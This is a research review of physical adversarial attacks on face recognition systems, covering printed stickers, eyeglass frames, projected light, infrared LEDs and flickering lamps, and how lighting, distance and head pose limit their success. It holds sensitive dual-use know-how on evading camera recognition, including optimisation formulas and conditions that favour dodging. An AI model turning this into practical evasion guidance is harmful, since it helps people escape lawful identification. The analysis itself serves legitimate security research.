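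Zheng and colleagues moved their camera on a rail to control the viewing angle precisely. They tested angles up to 5° to either side and 2° up or down, at a distance of 50 cm. At 5°, a flat surface looks only 0.4% narrower than it does head-on. The experiment can compare two attack designs fairly, but it gives almost no evidence about how either would perform against a camera on a lamppost.

### Compression

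OSAC estimates that a camera 1,920 pixels wide can handle three to five people side by side if its video is uncompressed. Many camera systems compress video to save bandwidth and storage. Common formats divide the picture into blocks, describe each block as a mixture of coarse and fine variation, and round off the fine part most heavily. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) says that JPEG compression can weaken attack patterns because of this loss of fine detail. Video formats also usually store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction. At 10 metres in the example, this leaves one colour sample for every 5.6 mm of face, so stripes that differ only in colour need to be twice as wide as black and white ones.

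Strong compression can remove an attack, but it can also remove the detail needed to identify the person. The *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* benchmark compressed aligned face photos to 1,024 bytes, including photos digitally altered to mislead recognition. JPEG 2000, an older format, removed the attacks best but preserved identity worst. After JPEG 2000 compression, about 38% of same-person pairs from one set of unaltered photos failed to match at a threshold that accepts one in 10,000 different-person pairs. The codec that preserved identity best at 112 pixels was the worst at removing attacks. These attacks were subtle changes to still images, and boldly coloured glasses would probably withstand compression better.

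### Designing a pattern for many conditions

Attack designers have had a partial answer to these problems since 2017. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, which means designing a pattern to work on average over many simulated viewing conditions. Borsukiewicz and colleagues still described it in 2026 as the standard approach to physical attacks. In its original form, the designer looks for the altered picture *x′* that maximises

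E*ₜ*∼*ᴛ* [ log P(*y* | *t*(*x′*)) − λ · *d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*)) ]

Here *x* is the original picture, and *t* is one simulated condition, such as a certain distance, tilt and brightness, drawn at random from a chosen range *T*. P is the probability the model assigns to *y*, the answer the attacker wants. The function *d* measures how different the altered picture looks from the original, and λ sets how much that difference counts. E is the average over the conditions in *T*.

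For their face stickers, Zheng and colleagues replaced the probability with the similarity score. In the dodging version, the designer minimises the average of

(1 + cos(*f*(*xₖ*), *f*(*a*))) / 2

over many simulated conditions *k*, plus a penalty for abrupt colour changes. In this expression *xₖ* is the face with the sticker in condition *k*, *a* is the reference photo and *f* turns a picture into a vector. For impersonation, the reference photo shows the target and the plus sign becomes a minus.

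The averaging works because a pattern tuned to one exact view often relies on details that a small shift or a little blur would destroy. Such a pattern scores badly on average, so the search favours designs that tolerate change. Athalye and colleagues computed one altered version of each of 1,000 photographs and tested it under 1,000 random simulated conditions. On average, the model gave the chosen wrong answer in 96.4% of them. They also 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They took 100 photos of each from many viewpoints, and the model gave the intended wrong answer in 82% of the turtle photos and 59% of the baseball photos.

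Athalye and colleagues say that the method "gives no guarantees" for views outside the chosen range. The calculation does not optimise the pattern for those views, though it may still work there, and theirs worked even though the simulation of light and printing was crude. For the printed objects, the longest simulated camera distance was only 1.2 times the shortest, and the brightness varied from half to double. Someone who walks towards a camera from 10 metres away to 4 metres away changes the distance by a factor of 2.5.

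Later designers have often simulated wider ranges. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* lists common settings, including a fivefold range of sizes, which would cover that walk. It also lists rotations of up to 15° either way, changes in brightness and contrast, and random noise. It does not list motion blur or video compression, and changing the overall brightness does not simulate a shadow across half a face. A designer could add all three effects, but would have to anticipate them.

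Designing an attack pattern for a wider range of conditions helps it succeed. In the simulations in *Patch Attack Invariance* (2021), patches designed at a single camera distance of 7 units scored 0.31 on a summary measure of success, while those designed over distances of 4 to 10 units scored 0.67. But Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range generally requires a larger change to the picture, and that no solution exists if the range is too wide. A pair of glasses can already use any printable colour, so to cover a wider range its designer mostly has to make the frames bigger and more noticeable.

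An average success rate can also hide failures in particular conditions. A pattern with an average success rate of 90% may fail every time in one condition out of ten, and that condition may occur at the point in a walk where the face is closest to the camera and clearest.

### Why a poor image may help dodging and hinder impersonation

The evidence so far suggests that street conditions weaken attack patterns. But the same conditions also lower the match score, which is what a dodger wants, so they do not necessarily make dodging harder.

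Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, blurred or shrank police custody photos and searched for the same people in a gallery of sharp ones. Scores between photos of the same person fell as the quality dropped, while scores between different people barely changed. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, set a match threshold of 0.495 on good photos, with 12,926 people in the gallery, and kept it for degraded ones. Although nobody in the experiment was trying to evade recognition, the share of people in the gallery whom the system accepted fell from 99.8% to 33.0% with about 6 pixels between the eyes, and to 0.9% with about 5. The system still rejected practically everyone who was not in the gallery.

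The example camera would drop to six pixels only at about 38 metres, so at 10 metres the pixel count alone would probably do little to help a wanted person avoid recognition. At any distance, blur can have the same effect as losing pixels. In the same experiment, moderate blur without a loss of pixels also cut acceptance to 33.0%. Accessories add to the effect, as *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) shows for ordinary sunglasses without any attack pattern. Combining sunglasses with blur or low resolution shifted same-person scores almost twice as far as either did alone, relative to the spread of the scores.

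The two aims respond differently because they have opposite conditions for success:

- Dodging: the wearer's normal score with her own photo, minus the pattern's effect, is below the threshold.
- Impersonation: her normal score with the target's photo, plus the pattern's effect, is above the threshold.

Poor images weaken the pattern's effect in both dodging and impersonation. Even without the pattern, they lower the attacker's match score with her own photo, which helps dodging. Her score with the target's photo is low without the pattern and stays about as low in poor images, so nothing makes up for the weaker pattern in an impersonation.

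| Image quality | Score with her own photo, bare face | The same, with dodging pattern | Score with target's photo, with impersonation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.80 | 0.35 (dodging succeeds) | 0.45 (impersonation succeeds) |
| Slightly soft | 0.70 | 0.50 (fails) | 0.25 (fails) |
| Poor | 0.45 | 0.35 (succeeds) | 0.15 (fails) |
| Very poor | 0.35 | 0.30 (no pattern needed) | 0.12 (fails) |

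Dodging fails in the second row because the pattern has faded while the face is still easy to recognise. In the third row, a pattern with less than a quarter of its original effect is enough for dodging to succeed. A middle zone where dodging fails is plausible wherever a pattern relies on finer detail than recognition does, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given attack has one and where it lies.

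Dodging is also easier than impersonation in measured scores, even in good conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested stickers on ten wearers at 50 cm. The stickers lowered the average score against the wearer's own photo from 0.92 to 0.31, but raised the average score against a target's photo only from 0.09 to 0.30. At a threshold of 0.40, chosen here for illustration, the average scores of nine wearers would count as successful dodging and those of two as successful impersonation. The starting score of 0.92 came from reference photos taken with the same phone at the same distance. A street image compared with a custody photo would usually start with a lower score, so a dodger would not need to reduce it as much.

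An operator could lower the threshold in bad conditions. Pangelinan and colleagues calculated the effect by choosing the threshold that balanced the two kinds of error at each quality level. With 6 pixels between the eyes, the system accepted 89.5% of the listed people but wrongly matched about 11% of those not listed. With 5 pixels, it accepted 64.4% and wrongly matched about 35%, an unworkable rate on a street. Requiring ten separately trained models to agree on the best match worked better at 6 pixels, with 84.2% accepted and 3.3% wrongly matched. The ten models differed only in their random starting values, and the researchers did not test them against attack patterns.

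## Laboratory tests that vary lighting, distance and pose

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published five studies that changed conditions the 2016 eyeglass experiment had kept constant. They dimmed lamps, moved cameras and asked wearers to turn their heads, then measured how well the attack pattern still worked. The samples are small, and the longest reported camera distance is 70 centimetres.

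### Distances from 30 to 70 centimetres

Only Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) varied the distance to a wearer's face. In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, they tested FaceAdv, an attack that uses three small paper stickers worn on places such as the brow, the bridge of the nose and the crease beside the mouth. They computed the stickers with full access to three recognition models: ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet. As in 2016, each model had to assign every image to one of a fixed set of people, here 153, without a match threshold. Ten student volunteers wore the stickers in front of a webcam. In the standard condition, they faced the camera directly from 50 cm away, in light of 130 lux.

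| Distance | Dodging, ArcFace | Dodging, CosFace and FaceNet | Impersonation, ArcFace | Impersonation, CosFace | Impersonation, FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 87.5% | 100% | 4.17% | 29.17% | 45.83% |
| 50 cm | 75% | 100% | 4.17% | 29.17% | 54.17% |
| 70 cm | 37.5% | 100% | 8.33% | 29.17% | 33.33% |

Moving back by 20 cm reportedly halved the success of dodging against ArcFace, but that result seems to come from a much smaller sample than the paper suggests.

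Shen and colleagues report taking about 110 frames from a 20-second video of each volunteer and counting the share of frames in which the attack worked. That would give about 1,100 frames for each dodging rate and 3,300 for each impersonation rate, since every volunteer tried to pass as three other people. Rates based on so many frames could take almost any value. Yet of the 60 separate physical results in the paper, 57 are multiples of 1/8 (for dodging) or 1/24 (for impersonation), allowing for rounding. Two of the other three miss a multiple by less than 0.05 percentage points. The researchers most likely scored whole trials as pass or fail, with eight people and three targets each. Their digital results do fit the image counts they describe. For example, 63.17% is 379 of 600 images.

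If this is right, dodging against ArcFace worked for seven people at 30 cm, six at 50 cm and three at 70 cm. If distance had no effect and three people's results changed by chance between 50 and 70 cm, all three would change in the same direction one time in four, so the difference is too weak to establish an effect of distance. The true success rate behind the perfect scores could also be well below 100%, because an attack that works for only 70% of people would still succeed with all eight in about one sample out of 17.

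Optics also give little reason to expect a decline over this range. With the 65° webcam lens from the earlier example, a face 70 cm away would have roughly 70 to 90 pixels between the eyes, depending on whether the camera's long side was upright. That is at least twice as many as in ArcFace's 112-pixel template, so the software would have shrunk the face at all three distances. On a street, a face 10 metres away may have fewer pixels than the template, and the FaceAdv test included no such faces.

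### Light from 30 to 850 lux

Shen and colleagues also tested three light levels at 50 cm. Their results, converted to numbers of people, show that dodging worked against ArcFace for four of eight people at 30 lux and six of eight at 130 and 250 lux. Against the other two models, it worked for all eight at every level. Impersonation against FaceNet succeeded most often at the standard 130 lux, in 13 of 24 attempts, compared with 7 at 30 lux and about 10 at 250 lux.

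The paper labels 130 lux "sunny day", although its "strong indoor light" is almost twice as bright. The label may refer to a room on a sunny day. A living room in the evening can have 130 lux, whereas an overcast sky gives at least seven times as much light and direct midday sun up to about 770 times as much. The result is therefore not evidence about outdoor daylight.

In a 2019 follow-up to their eyeglass experiment, Sharif and his colleagues tested brighter light. They trained a neural network to produce eyeglass patterns that resembled real designs and misled the recognition model. The same three authors wore the glasses against four models, two based on the network from 2016 and two on a smaller network called OpenFace. A lamp stood about 45° to the wearer's left, and a dimmer varied the light from about 110 to 850 lux, which the team compared to a dim corridor and a bright shop. At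 the four levels above the dimmest, dodging succeeded in 96% of video frames on average and impersonation in 61%.

These frames worked under changing light because the researchers had photographed each wearer at five light levels, modelled how the printed colours changed with the light, and designed the pattern to work at all five. When Sharif tried to dodge recognition with frames designed without this step, his average success rate fell from 88% to 40%. That comparison involves one person and four models, and its p-value of 0.06 narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Still, a drop that large is a good reason to distrust any success rate for a pattern designed under one light and used under another.

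The follow-up also included a control that the 2016 experiment lacked. The team edited image files to add patterned glasses not designed to mislead the models. These caused a wrong identification in about 8% of attempts with the ten-person version of the older network and 27% with the 143-person version. Retraining the models on pictures with such glasses reduced the rates to 3% and 5%. For the two OpenFace models, the rates were 14% and 22%. The attack frames had a success rate of at least 75% in every dodging test, so the computed pattern probably caused most of the errors.

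Zheng and colleagues tested their forehead stickers with a ring light 50 cm in front of the wearer. They set the light to dark, normal or bright, but did not give values in lux. They also filmed four facial expressions, and evaluated 5,880 images of ten people. The table shows average similarity to the wearer's own reference photo, first with a bare face and then with the sticker, for the three people whose dodging results they broke down by condition.

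| Light and expression | Person 4 | Person 7 | Person 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, neutral | 0.81 → 0.38 | 0.92 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.48 |
| Normal, neutral | 0.83 → 0.38 | 0.95 → 0.38 | 0.93 → 0.46 |
| Bright, neutral | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.96 → 0.29 | 0.90 → 0.43 |
| Normal, happy | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.94 → 0.34 | 0.90 → 0.49 |
| Normal, sad | 0.66 → 0.18 | 0.93 → 0.35 | 0.79 → 0.43 |
| Normal, mouth open | 0.78 → 0.32 | 0.91 → 0.35 | 0.82 → 0.54 |

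Changing the light moved the scores with the sticker by at most 0.09. Expression mattered more for two of the three people. When person 4 looked sad, the score with the sticker fell by 0.20, but most of that came from the expression, which lowered the bare-face score by 0.17. When person 9 opened their mouth, the bare-face score fell from 0.93 to 0.82 while the score with the sticker rose from 0.46 to 0.54. The face became harder to recognise, but the drop caused by the sticker shrank by more, from 0.47 to 0.28. This is a small, measured example of the middle zone described earlier, where a worse image makes dodging harder.

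Light also made little difference in the impersonation tests. Across the three light levels, the stickers raised three wearers' scores against their targets from 0.03–0.22 to 0.37–0.42.

The stickers in the table were designed using simulated changes in brightness and photos with all four expressions. Zheng and colleagues compared them with stickers designed only for normal light and a neutral face, and concluded that the extra variety made the attack more robust. It lowered the dodging scores in every condition, but the average improvement was only slightly larger in dark and bright light (0.085) than in normal light with a neutral face (about 0.07), the one condition the simpler stickers were designed for. The extra variety therefore seems to have made the stickers better in general, and the results are weaker evidence that it helped them cope with changes in light.

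A ring light in front of the face also casts few shadows, so tests that use one can show whether a sticker still works when overall brightness changes, but not when low sun lights one cheek. Even in these favourable conditions, with a sticker measuring 13 by 5.8 cm, Zheng and colleagues called the performance of current attacks "far from satisfactory".

Singh, Momiyama and colleagues (2021), in *On Brightness Agnostic Adversarial Examples Against Face Recognition Systems*, included partial shadow, at least in the design stage. Their method brightens or darkens the whole picture and random rectangles within it, and makes these changes more difficult as the computation proceeds. They tested digitally added eyeglasses on four models, with 100 random brightness changes for each altered picture. Dodging succeeded in 53% to 78% of cases with their method, depending on the model, and in 42% to 63%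 with an ordinary design method.

Their physical test was much less realistic because nobody wore the glasses. They printed the altered face photos at nine brightness levels and photographed the prints from various angles. A dark print under a good lamp does not reproduce the camera noise of a dim street, and no print can be brighter than white paper. They report that their method's success rate was 24.67% better than an existing brightness method's and 39.96% better than the ordinary method's, but they give neither the underlying rates nor the light level in lux. These results support their method over the alternatives but cannot show how often the glasses would work on a real face.

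### Head turns and camera angles

A separate part of the 2019 eyeglass follow-up kept the light constant while the wearers moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. The movement covered an average of about 13° vertically and 17° horizontally. The team classified about 75 video frames per attack. Dodging succeeded in an average of 97% of frames, with a range of 81% to 100% across the 12 combinations of wearer and model.

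The team repeated the test with eyeglass frames made by its 2016 method, and the average dodging rate was 67%. Sharif, whom the 143-person model had failed to recognise in every photo in 2016, never dodged three of the four new models. The heads moved more this time, and the new models had learned to tolerate glasses. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but either would be a problem for the attack on a street, where people move freely and a supplier can retrain its model.

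Sharif and his colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all the frames to estimate the influence of each factor. Light level had no significant effect on attacks designed for varied light, but pose did. With the two models based on the 2016 network, each degree that the face turned away from the camera, vertically or sideways, multiplied the odds of success by about 0.94, which nearly halves them at 10°. Halving the odds lowers a success rate of 97% only to about 94%, but it lowers a rate of 68%, the average for impersonation in this test, to about 52%. With the OpenFace models, however, turning the face up or down by 10° roughly tripled the odds.

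In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) put a rectangular sticker on a hat pulled down to the eyes. They compared each photo with one of the same person in the same hat without the sticker, which separates the sticker's effect from the hat's. In the first test, ten people aged 5 to 36 faced the camera in even light. The sticker lowered the similarity to the wearer's own reference photo by more than 0.5 for everyone except two children under ten, whose similarity scores were lower to begin with.

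Four of the ten then wore the same stickers in 11 further conditions (eight head positions and three kinds of lighting). Their scores rose, but Komkov and Petiushko judged that the attack still worked, though they called the test set "crucially small". The scores stayed below 0.2 when the head leaned forward, and rose gradually as it tipped back and hid more of the sticker. A level head viewed from above looks much like a forward-leaning head viewed from eye level, so a camera on a lamppost might get a better view of a hat sticker. The researchers did not test this, and they did not measure the head angles or the light.

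They reported scores because a success rate would have depended on the threshold. For ArcFace, they cite thresholds from 0.328, which gives a false match rate of one in ten, to 0.823, which gives one in a thousand. Zheng and colleagues later reproduced the hat attack to compare it with their own, testing ten other people at 50 cm. The average score fell from 0.92 to 0.38, again dropping by more than 0.5 for eight of the ten. The attack would count as successful dodging for three or four people at the lowest threshold and for all ten at the highest. However, the highest threshold would sometimes reject person 4 even without a sticker, because their average score was then only 0.81 to 0.83.

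Shen and colleagues measured the largest head turns, 20° in each of four directions. Against ArcFace, they placed the stickers mainly on the left side of the face. Impersonation worked in 1 of 24 attempts from the front, 7 when the head turned to show that side and none when it turned the other way. Eight people is a very small sample, but the change has an obvious cause, since the second turn hid most of the stickers. A passer-by cannot keep the stickered side of the face towards every camera on a street.

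Dodging, by contrast, still worked against ArcFace for six of the eight people when the stickers were almost out of view, the same number as from the front. The stickers' pattern alone is unlikely to explain this. The turned head, the covered skin or the fixed set of possible answers may have contributed, but Shen and colleagues did not report results for plain stickers or for bare faces in each pose.

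In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) ran a digital control test in which they pasted pieces of other people's foreheads onto face photos. This was enough to dodge ArcFace in 5.7% of cases and FaceNet in 68.2%. The FaceAdv stickers' perfect record against FaceNet could therefore come partly from covering part of the face.

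Zheng and colleagues moved the camera on a rail instead, covering a smaller range of angles than the head movement in the eyeglass follow-up. They also assumed little movement in their design process, varying the size of the face by only 6%, equivalent to moving about 3 cm nearer or farther at a distance of 50 cm.

### From image files to printed stickers

Printing and wearing the stickers reduced impersonation success much more than any measured change in light or distance. In the FaceAdv experiment, impersonation succeeded in 63% to 95% of digital images, depending on the model, but in only 4% to 54% of physical attempts. Dodging success fell from 84% to 75% against ArcFace and stayed at 100% against the other two models.

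The size of the impersonation gap is uncertain because the digital rates count images, while the physical ones probably count whole trials. Shen and colleagues do not explain what a trial needed to pass. If most of its frames had to match the target, an attack that worked in a third of the frames every time would score 33% when counted by image and 0% when counted by trial. Still, the change is in the same direction as in the 2016 experiment, and the gap is so large that the counting method probably does not explain all of it.

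Shen and colleagues also built their own version of the 2019 eyeglass attack. Its physical impersonation rate was 0% against all three models, and dodging worked for only four or five of the eight people. In the original tests, impersonation had succeeded in 68% of frames on average. They blame the small area of the glasses and the use of newer models, which were harder to fool and had been trained on much larger photo collections.

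The zeros may have other causes. Sharif and his colleagues replaced a target when an impersonation failed, and tried 22 targets to obtain their 12 reported results, whereas Shen and colleagues used three randomly chosen targets throughout. The reproduction may also have been weaker than the original. In a small check on VGGFace, a network of the type used in the original tests, its physical impersonation rate was 11.2%, apparently one success in nine attempts. The original team's three wearers had succeeded in 89%, 28% and 3% of frames against the team's own 143-person version of that network. The zeros are therefore a strong reason not to apply the original 68% to newer models, though they do not prove that the eyeglasses cannot work on them.

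### Attacking a model without access to it

All these physical tests used white-box attacks. Several of the teams also checked what happens when the pattern meets a different model, and the loss was usually large:

- In the eyeglass follow-up, only 20% to 52% of the frames that had achieved dodging against one type of network also did so against the other.
- In the digital tests by Singh and colleagues, brightness-resistant glasses achieved dodging in 68% of cases on average when the designers had the model, and about 30% when they did not.
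- The impersonation stickers of Zheng and colleagues raised the average score against the target by 0.21 on ArcFace, but by only 0.08 to 0.12 on three other models.

Designing Singh and colleagues' glasses to account for brightness raised the attack's success rate by about 15 percentage points on average, but losing access to the model lowered it by more than twice as much. An attacker who prepared carefully for daylight could still fail because the police use different software.

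Kaznacheev and colleagues found an exception when they designed a forehead patch using only ArcFace's similarity scores. The patch worked better against FaceNet than against ArcFace. But FaceNet was also the model that an ordinary piece of someone else's forehead often misled, so the result may be due more to FaceNet than to the patch.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on faces has added new kinds of attack more than new measurements of how lighting, distance and pose affect them. Kaznacheev and colleagues compared room light with daylight, but their ten participants were walking, so distance changed along with the other conditions. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, attacked near-infrared systems using a transparent ink that absorbs infrared light. They report an average physical success rate of 82.46%,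 compared with 64.18% for an earlier eyeglass attack, and say that the ink remained effective across face postures. These systems light the face with their own infrared lamps, so the result does little to predict how well a visible pattern would work in changing daylight.

Researchers who attack software for detecting people and objects have tested a wider range of conditions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports photographs of 30 kinds of patch taken at five light levels, from 3, 6 and 9 metres away, and at angles up to 90° to either side. The attacks weakened with distance. The detector's average precision, a measure of how reliably it finds and labels objects, rose from 60% close to the patch to 85% at 9 metres.

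*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials at every combination of distance and angle, with a person wearing the patch. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and when facing the camera, and less well at 30° to either side. Bagley and colleagues expected a similarly regular decline with angle for patches on cut-out figures, but some patches still had an effect at extreme angles. They described physical performance as "erratic".

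These results broadly agree with the optics, but their numbers do not apply to face recognition, because a patch on the body can be much larger than a pair of glasses and a detector only has to find a person, not identify one. The experimental designs would still work well for faces. Running twenty trials at each of several distances, with bare-faced and plain-sticker controls, would answer questions about face recognition that the FaceAdv data leave open.

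### The tested ranges and the street

| Study | People in the varied tests | Distance | Light | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 eyeglass follow-up | 3 | Fixed, not stated | About 110–850 lux | Head movement covering 13° vertically and 17° sideways |
| Komkov and Petiushko | 4 | Not stated | Three kinds, not measured | Eight head positions, not measured |
| Shen and colleagues | 10 stated, probably 8 | 30–70 cm | 30–250 lux | 20° in four directions |
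| Zheng and colleagues | 10, with breakdowns for a few | 50 cm | Three ring-light levels, not measured | 5° to either side, 2° up or down |
| Singh and colleagues | None (printed photos) | Not stated | Nine print brightness levels | Various, not measured |
| Street camera | Any passer-by | Several metres, changing with every step | 5–20 lux under street lamps, 1,000–100,000 lux by day | Any head turn, plus 13–31° from above for a lamppost camera 4–10 metres away |

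The two ranges measured in lux, 30 to 250 and 110 to 850, are both brighter than a lamplit pavement and dimmer than an overcast day. Streets have this much light around dawn and dusk, and a station concourse may stay within these ranges, but the tests did not cover ordinary daylight or a typical street at night. The tested distances do not overlap with those between street cameras and passers-by. The tested poses are closest to street conditions, since a 20° turn is common among passers-by, but no test combined that turn with a distant camera or poor light.

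| Study | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 eyeglass follow-up | Frames designed for several indoor light levels can work at all of them | How often they work for other people, or in light the designer did not sample |
| Komkov and Petiushko | A hat sticker lowers similarity scores far more than the hat alone | How the effect changes per degree or per lux |
| Shen and colleagues | Impersonation is much harder with printed stickers than on image files, and depends on which side of the face the camera sees | Whether success falls with distance |
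| Zheng and colleagues | Which of two stickers works better under the same close, even lighting | How either copes with shadow, large head turns or low resolution |
| Singh and colleagues | Designing for brightness changes helps in simulation and on flat prints | How often the glasses work when someone wears them |

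## Tests of attacks that use added light

In some physical attacks, the attacker changes the light instead of wearing a printed pattern. A projector can throw a pattern onto the face, infrared LEDs can brighten parts of it, a flickering lamp can put stripes across the picture, and a carefully placed bulb can change the shadows. Surrounding light matters more for these attacks than for printed ones. Ink reflects a fixed share of the light that reaches it, so a printed pattern keeps roughly the same contrast in a dim room and under a bright sky, as long as the camera exposes correctly. A lamp adds a fixed amount of light, which may be most of the light on a face at night and almost none of it at noon.

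### The same source indoors and outdoors

If the surroundings put *A* lux on a face and the attacker's source adds *S* lux, the lit skin becomes brighter by a factor of

1 + *S*/*A*

The table applies this to a source that adds 100 lux, an amount chosen for illustration.

| Setting | Existing light | Increase from 100 added lux | Added light needed for a 77% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamplit pavement, darker stretch | 5 lux | 2,000% | 4 lux |
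| Lamplit pavement, brighter stretch | 20 lux | 500% | 15 lux |
| Standard room in the FaceAdv sticker tests | 130 lux | 77% | 100 lux |
| Overcast sky | 10,000 lux | 1% | 7,700 lux |
| Midday sun | 100,000 lux | 0.1% | 77,000 lux |

Cameras usually store pixel values that rise roughly as the light to the power 1/2.2. At a fixed exposure, the added light would raise skin recorded at 120 out of 255 to about 155 in the room but only to 120.5 under the overcast sky, a change that camera noise would normally hide. On the lamplit pavement, the skin would reach the maximum value of 255 and lose detail unless the camera reduced the exposure.

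### Projectors

Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, tested 50 people in a room with fixed lighting, using a webcam and a commercial projector. They had full access to two open-source models, FaceNet and SphereFace, and also tried light patterns designed on FaceNet against a commercial system. When 25 people tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson, 23 succeeded against FaceNet, 21 against SphereFace and 15 against the commercial system. Ten others tried to avoid being recognized, and all ten succeeded against the open-source models and seven against the commercial system.

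The match threshold was strict, accepting one in 10,000 pairs of different people, but the scoring favoured the attacker. Each attempt lasted about 30 seconds, and a single image above the threshold counted as a successful impersonation. If an attempt produced 300 independent images, a pattern that worked in only 1% of them would succeed in 95% of attempts. Neighbouring video images resemble each other, so the scoring helped the attacker less than this example suggests. The researchers give no separate rule for dodging. If a single image below the threshold was enough, the perfect dodging scores are almost no evidence that the attack would defeat a street camera, which may need only one good image to identify someone.

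Nguyen and colleagues list strong ambient or directional light among the causes of failure, because it overpowers the projection. They did not test different environments systematically, and they assumed that the attacker could adjust the equipment to the site beforehand. Some attempts also failed because the light covered so much of the face that the software no longer detected it, which defeats an impersonation but would help someone trying to avoid recognition.

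Two projector studies from 2025 also focus on impersonation. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a phone camera in an office with fixed lighting. Its ten subjects were five real people and five masks or head moulds. It reports success rates near 100%, counting the best of three photos. The researchers set the thresholds to maximise accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of photos for testing whether two pictures show the same person, but a watchlist search needs a stricter threshold.

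In *ProjAttacker* (2025), Liu, Wei and colleagues designed patterns by simulating how projected and natural light mix on skin and how a camera processes the result. They also aimed to get past liveness detection, which checks that a camera is seeing a live person and not, for example, a photograph. *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025) describes using the spectrum of sunlight in the simulation, which helps predict the mixed colours but does not make a projector bright enough to compete with the sun. The team reports 50 physical tests with negligible errors in aligning the pattern with the face. They consider the attack well suited to access control, phone unlocking and attendance systems, all of which are close-range uses.

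### Infrared light and camera filters

People cannot see infrared, but many camera sensors respond to it. In *Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018), one experimenter wore a cap with infrared LEDs that lit his face. He turned his head as far as he could during a five-second video, and the software found no face in any frame. The researchers give no camera distance or room light level.

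The same experimenter also tried to impersonate four people against FaceNet. The researchers scored each pair of photos by the distance between them, with lower scores meaning more similar faces. The system would accept two photos as the same person if they scored below 1.242. The researchers chose the targets at random from people whose photos were already fairly close to his, with scores of 1.27 to 1.37. He had up to ten minutes per target to adjust the lights while watching the score, which a passer-by cannot do. All four scores fell below the threshold, one of them by less than 0.01.

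The study's best-known figure, a success rate of over 70%, comes from simulated light on photographs. The simulation found a working pattern in 73% to 76% of cases for the targets most similar to the attacker, but in only 14% to 19% for the least similar group tested. A later summary in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless lists the attack as more than 77% successful on "real faces".

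Zhou and colleagues kept their physical test small because of health concerns. They estimated that the LEDs could put up to 2,100 watts per square metre on the skin, about 50% more than sunlight, so the experimenter rested for five minutes after each minute of exposure. If the LEDs reach that calculated maximum, small lit spots might be visible to an unfiltered camera even outdoors, but the researchers expected brighter places to require more or stronger LEDs.

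Researchers disagree about whether camera filters defeat this attack. Wang and colleagues say that infrared-blocking filters have made it less practical. Zhou and colleagues found that all the phone and laptop cameras they checked still responded to infrared, and argued that surveillance cameras cannot filter it out because they need it at night. Both arguments can hold for the same street camera, because many surveillance cameras use a blocking filter by day and move it away at night to record in black and white. The filter protects these cameras in daylight, when sunlight would also reduce the LEDs' effect, but not after dark. Some other cameras record in colour at night and keep the filter in place.

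In night mode, many cameras also switch on their own infrared illuminators, which reduce the relative effect of the attacker's light. Light from a small lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so a person who walks from 10 metres to 4 metres away receives about six times as much light from an illuminator beside the camera. LEDs worn on a cap stay the same distance from the face, so the light they add does not increase. If they doubled the brightness of the skin at 10 metres, they would add only about 16% at 4 metres, assuming that the illuminator supplied nearly all the other light. The attack would therefore weaken as the person approached and the camera captured the face in more detail.

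Lux measures only visible light, so two places with the same lux reading can differ greatly in how much infrared the attacker has to compete with. White LED lighting contains almost no infrared, while sunlight contains a lot.

### Flickering lamps and exposure time

Fang and colleagues used a lamp that flickered too fast for people to see. Most digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another. The lamp is on for some rows and off for others, which leaves light and dark stripes across the face in the picture.

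The team photographed three volunteers with a phone 18 to 28 cm away. Wide stripes stopped two face detectors, MTCNN and RetinaFace, from finding any face at any distance tested. Against a third, Dlib, the attack's success rate fell from 97.67% at 18 cm to 92.67% at 28 cm. The 92.67% figure does not fit the reported 30 striped photos per distance, so the sample size is unclear. A software filter restored detection in many pictures with narrower stripes but in none with the widest.

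The study also reports "dodging" rates of up to 100%, but the researchers used the term in an unusual way. They photographed two people under the flickering lamp and counted a success when the software matched them to each other. A custody photograph taken in steady light has no stripes, so these rates do not show whether a listed person would escape recognition.

The camera settings also make the detection result hard to apply to a street. The study used an exposure of 1/4000 of a second and high sensitivity to compensate. A street camera at night might expose each row for 1/50 of a second, 80 times as long. Even the slowest flicker in the study would go through ten cycles in that time, and the stripes would largely average out. A bright day allows short exposures, but daylight then lights the dark stripes too. If the lamp adds 100 lux under a 10,000-lux sky, the light and dark stripes differ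 by only 1%. The attack therefore needs a short exposure in dim surroundings, a combination that automatic exposure rarely produces.

Distance is also a problem because the face shrinks in the picture as it moves away, while the width of the stripes depends on the timing of the lamp and shutter and stays the same. Through the same phone lens, a face at 10 metres would cover about one fifty-fifth as many rows as at 18 cm and could fit inside a single stripe. A camera with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, would record no stripes.

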